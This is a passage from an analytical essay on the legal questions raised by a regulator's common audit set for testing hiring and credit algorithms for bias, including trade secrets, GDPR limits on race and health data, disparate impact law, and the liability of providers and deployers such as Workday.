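Companies often object that an audit would expose their trade secrets. Source code and training data can be trade secrets, and Colorado lets developers and deployers withhold them if they disclose that they have done so. But when an agency tests a product on its own set of people, it produces the selection rates itself, and reporting that the product selected 42% of one group and 60% of another reveals very little about how the product works. EU trade secrets law also generally allows someone who has lawfully acquired a product to study and test it, unless a valid contract forbids this.

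European market surveillance authorities must respect commercial secrecy but also publish information relevant to protecting users. An agency could satisfy both duties by publishing rates with their margins of error and keeping individual scores confidential. Individual scores would be more sensitive, because a competitor with enough of them could train a copy of the model.

Terms of use are a greater obstacle for outside testers who lack special powers. In the United States, people once feared that breaking them could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) involved researchers who wanted to create fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington concluded that merely violating the sites' terms would not break the act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which makes such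 a prosecution even less likely. Outside testers can still be sued for breach of contract, but a European authority that uses its power to acquire products under a false identity is in a much safer position.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues question whether an auditor can learn enough by querying a model. An auditor who can see a model's internal workings can search more effectively for inputs that make it fail, and can study why it fails. The researchers suggest giving auditors this access on secure premises or through restricted connections, so that the model does not leak.

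Their argument is strongest for rare failures and for explanations. An agency can measure which of two hiring models has the larger gap between men and women without seeing inside either. It may need to see inside a model to order a particular correction, for example because one variable stands in for race. The EU's rule on source code makes code a last resort, so it fits a common audit quite well. However, the rule refers to tests based on the provider's own data, and an authority could lose time on those before it sees the code.

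### When EU law allows data on race or health

An agency that compares racial groups has to know who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on this list, so comparing women and men is legally much simpler. Exceptions to the ban include explicit consent and laws that allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

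The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a limited permission to use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models. In their January 2026 opinion on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended allowing this only where strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported. The final text includes that condition for everyone. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must:

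- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough
- limit the reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes
- restrict access to authorised people and document it
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
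- record why they needed it.

Companies can already use this permission. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that the professional association Isaca is urging banks to test their credit-scoring models for bias now, because retraining a biased model takes months. Article 4a permits such tests but does not itself require them.

It is nearly useless for a common audit set. It covers providers and deployers, not public agencies. A bank could not use it to send customers' ethnicity to an agency or to pool the data with a rival's. Even a bank's own test file would have to go once the bank had corrected the bias. (It is unclear how the ban on sharing fits with an authority's right to full access to a provider's test data.)

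An agency therefore needs another legal basis, preferably a national law written for the purpose. Such a law could build on the amendment's preamble, which describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. It should name the agency, the permitted uses of the data and how long the agency may keep the data. It should also forbid using the data to make decisions about the people in the set.

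### Keeping real people in a reusable set

The agency could instead recruit volunteers and ask for their consent, but consent given to a public authority is suspect under the GDPR because people may feel unable to refuse. Volunteers can also withdraw at any time. If a fifth of them leave a set with 1,000 people per group, the margin of error on a typical gap grows only from 4.3 to 4.8 points. The larger problem is that the agency can no longer compare this year's results directly with last year's, and would have to recalculate the old results for the people who remain.

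Removing names does little to hide people's identities. Suppose a file lists the postcode, sex and year of birth of everyone in a city of one million people. With 1,000 postcodes and 80 possible birth years, there are 160,000 combinations, so about six people share each one on average. If the file also lists each person's occupation, from a set of 100, there are 16 million combinations. If people were spread evenly at random across these, about 94% would have a combination that no one else shares.

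A provider that receives the audit set may recognise some of the people in it, because they could be its past customers. This threatens their privacy and lets the provider treat test cases differently from ordinary ones. If the provider instead sends its model to the agency, it never sees the audit set.

If the model has to stay with the provider, the agency can at least keep the race and health labels to itself. It sends only the information that the model normally uses, receives the decisions, and adds the labels afterwards. The Federal Reserve's study was similar in that the credit bureau never saw anyone's race. Withholding the labels does not fully conceal group membership when the input is a photograph, voice or name.

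Published totals can also reveal something about an individual. Suppose a company selects 412 of 1,000 people in one group. One person then withdraws, and the agency publishes a corrected figure of 411 out of 999. Anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that the company had selected that person. The agency can avoid this by rounding its figures and updating them only after several people have withdrawn.

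### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting an applicant for having a Black-sounding name. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Matched profiles mostly provide evidence of disparate treatment, while comparisons of selection rates provide evidence of disparate impact.

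A large gap doesn't prove illegal disparate impact. Under Title VII, a case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

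A common audit set could be especially valuable at the third step. Suppose that Company A's software and Company B's both identify 80% of the qualified people and are equally good at screening out the others, but have impact ratios of 0.70 and 0.90. An employer that uses Company A's product may be able to prove that the product predicts job performance, but the audit results would show that Company B's does so equally well with a smaller gap between groups. The applicant would still need evidence that this holds for the employer's own vacancies and that the cost is reasonable.

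US law also limits how a company can fix a gap between groups. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An agency therefore can't tell an employer to lower the threshold for one group, and the provider would have to change the model for everyone instead.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. The Act does not set a maximum gap, and there is no general European equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so an authority cannot treat a ratio of 0.70 as a breach in itself. The authority would have to show that the provider had neglected its duties, or an equality body or court would have to find indirect discrimination. European courts ask whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary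 means.

### The federal retreat and the state laws that remain

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed US agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The change went furthest in lending. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already stopped relying on statistical evidence alone and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A CFPB rule in force since 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the main regulator of national banks also removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

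Under this approach, a federal lending regulator would do little in response to a table showing large racial gaps in approvals. It might act if matched profiles that differed only in name got different decisions. An output test can't provide direct evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email.

The CFPB's rule may not survive in court. NCLC, a consumer-law group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of authority from Congress, regulators and judges. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. A court could reject the bureau's new interpretation, but it could equally conclude that the older one was wrong.

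Other laws still allow claims about unequal effects. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Title VII still allows such claims in employment. An Illinois law has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. California's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

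State civil rights agencies are now better placed than federal ones to act on a bad audit result. They could share the cost of an audit set, as insurance and banking regulators often share examinations, and each could apply its own state's legal standard to the same table of results.

### Whether the provider or the deployer is liable

A common audit mostly measures providers' products, but discrimination law mostly applies to the employers, lenders and others that deploy them. The leading American case on this mismatch is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

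Title VII covers employers and their agents. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 the court allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on this theory, but not his claims of intentional discrimination. The judge relied on the allegation that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria. On this reasoning, a company that only supplies a spreadsheet would not be liable.

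In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination action. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The court refused to dismiss the age claims, according to HR Dive. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports that by August the parties were disputing who had to hand over the applicant data. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

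The plaintiffs suing Workday have to assemble records from many employers, each with its own vacancies and settings. An agency with a common audit set could instead run Workday's software and its rivals' on the same people in a few standard configurations. Workday could reply that no real employer used those configurations, so a court would probably still want some of the employers' records.

Vendors can also use contracts to shift the cost of a lawsuit. Colorado's new law allows both developers and deployers of automated decision-making software to be held liable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado governor signed bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. It also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts involving that software (Holland & Knight, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law's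 disclosure duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before enforcing them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The UK has not settled who is responsible for harms from AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the law "patchy and confused". Several regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others. The committee also found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It recommends a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and strong sanctions.

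For now, a British comparison of hiring software would probably need several bodies. The Information Commissioner can investigate how companies use personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate suspected discrimination, but neither has a clear duty to test a whole market. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and a common audit could help identify them. If a product has a large gap on the common set at every reasonable setting, its provider is best placed to fix it. If the gap appears only in one employer's results, the cause is more likely to be that employer's settings, applicants or recruiters.

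### How a company can contest its result

A company can lose customers over a poor ranking even if no regulator fines it. Under the EU's general product rules, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure against a company and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In its own cases, the AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the file, except for confidential material, and can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

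The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, and name the companies. These rules would produce a list of offenders, not a table of every company's results. An agency that wants to publish the whole table, including companies that broke no rule, should have explicit legal authority.

American companies may find it hard to challenge a ranking directly. Courts usually review only final agency actions that have legal consequences, and a report may have none. For this reason, a federal appeals court refused in 2002 to review an Environmental Protection Agency report on second-hand smoke that the tobacco industry had challenged. Under the Information Quality Act, companies can still ask a federal agency to correct what it has published. They can also challenge the ranking as evidence if the agency later bases a penalty on it.

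A fair appeal is hard to reconcile with a secret audit set. A company that suspects mistakes will want to see the cases, but the agency can't reuse cases it has disclosed. The agency could disclose a random tenth of the set to the company's experts and then retire those cases. If the experts find 10 wrong labels among 200 people, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 2% and 8%. An independent expert could then check the remaining labels and recalculate every company's result, because the same errors may have helped or harmed its rivals.
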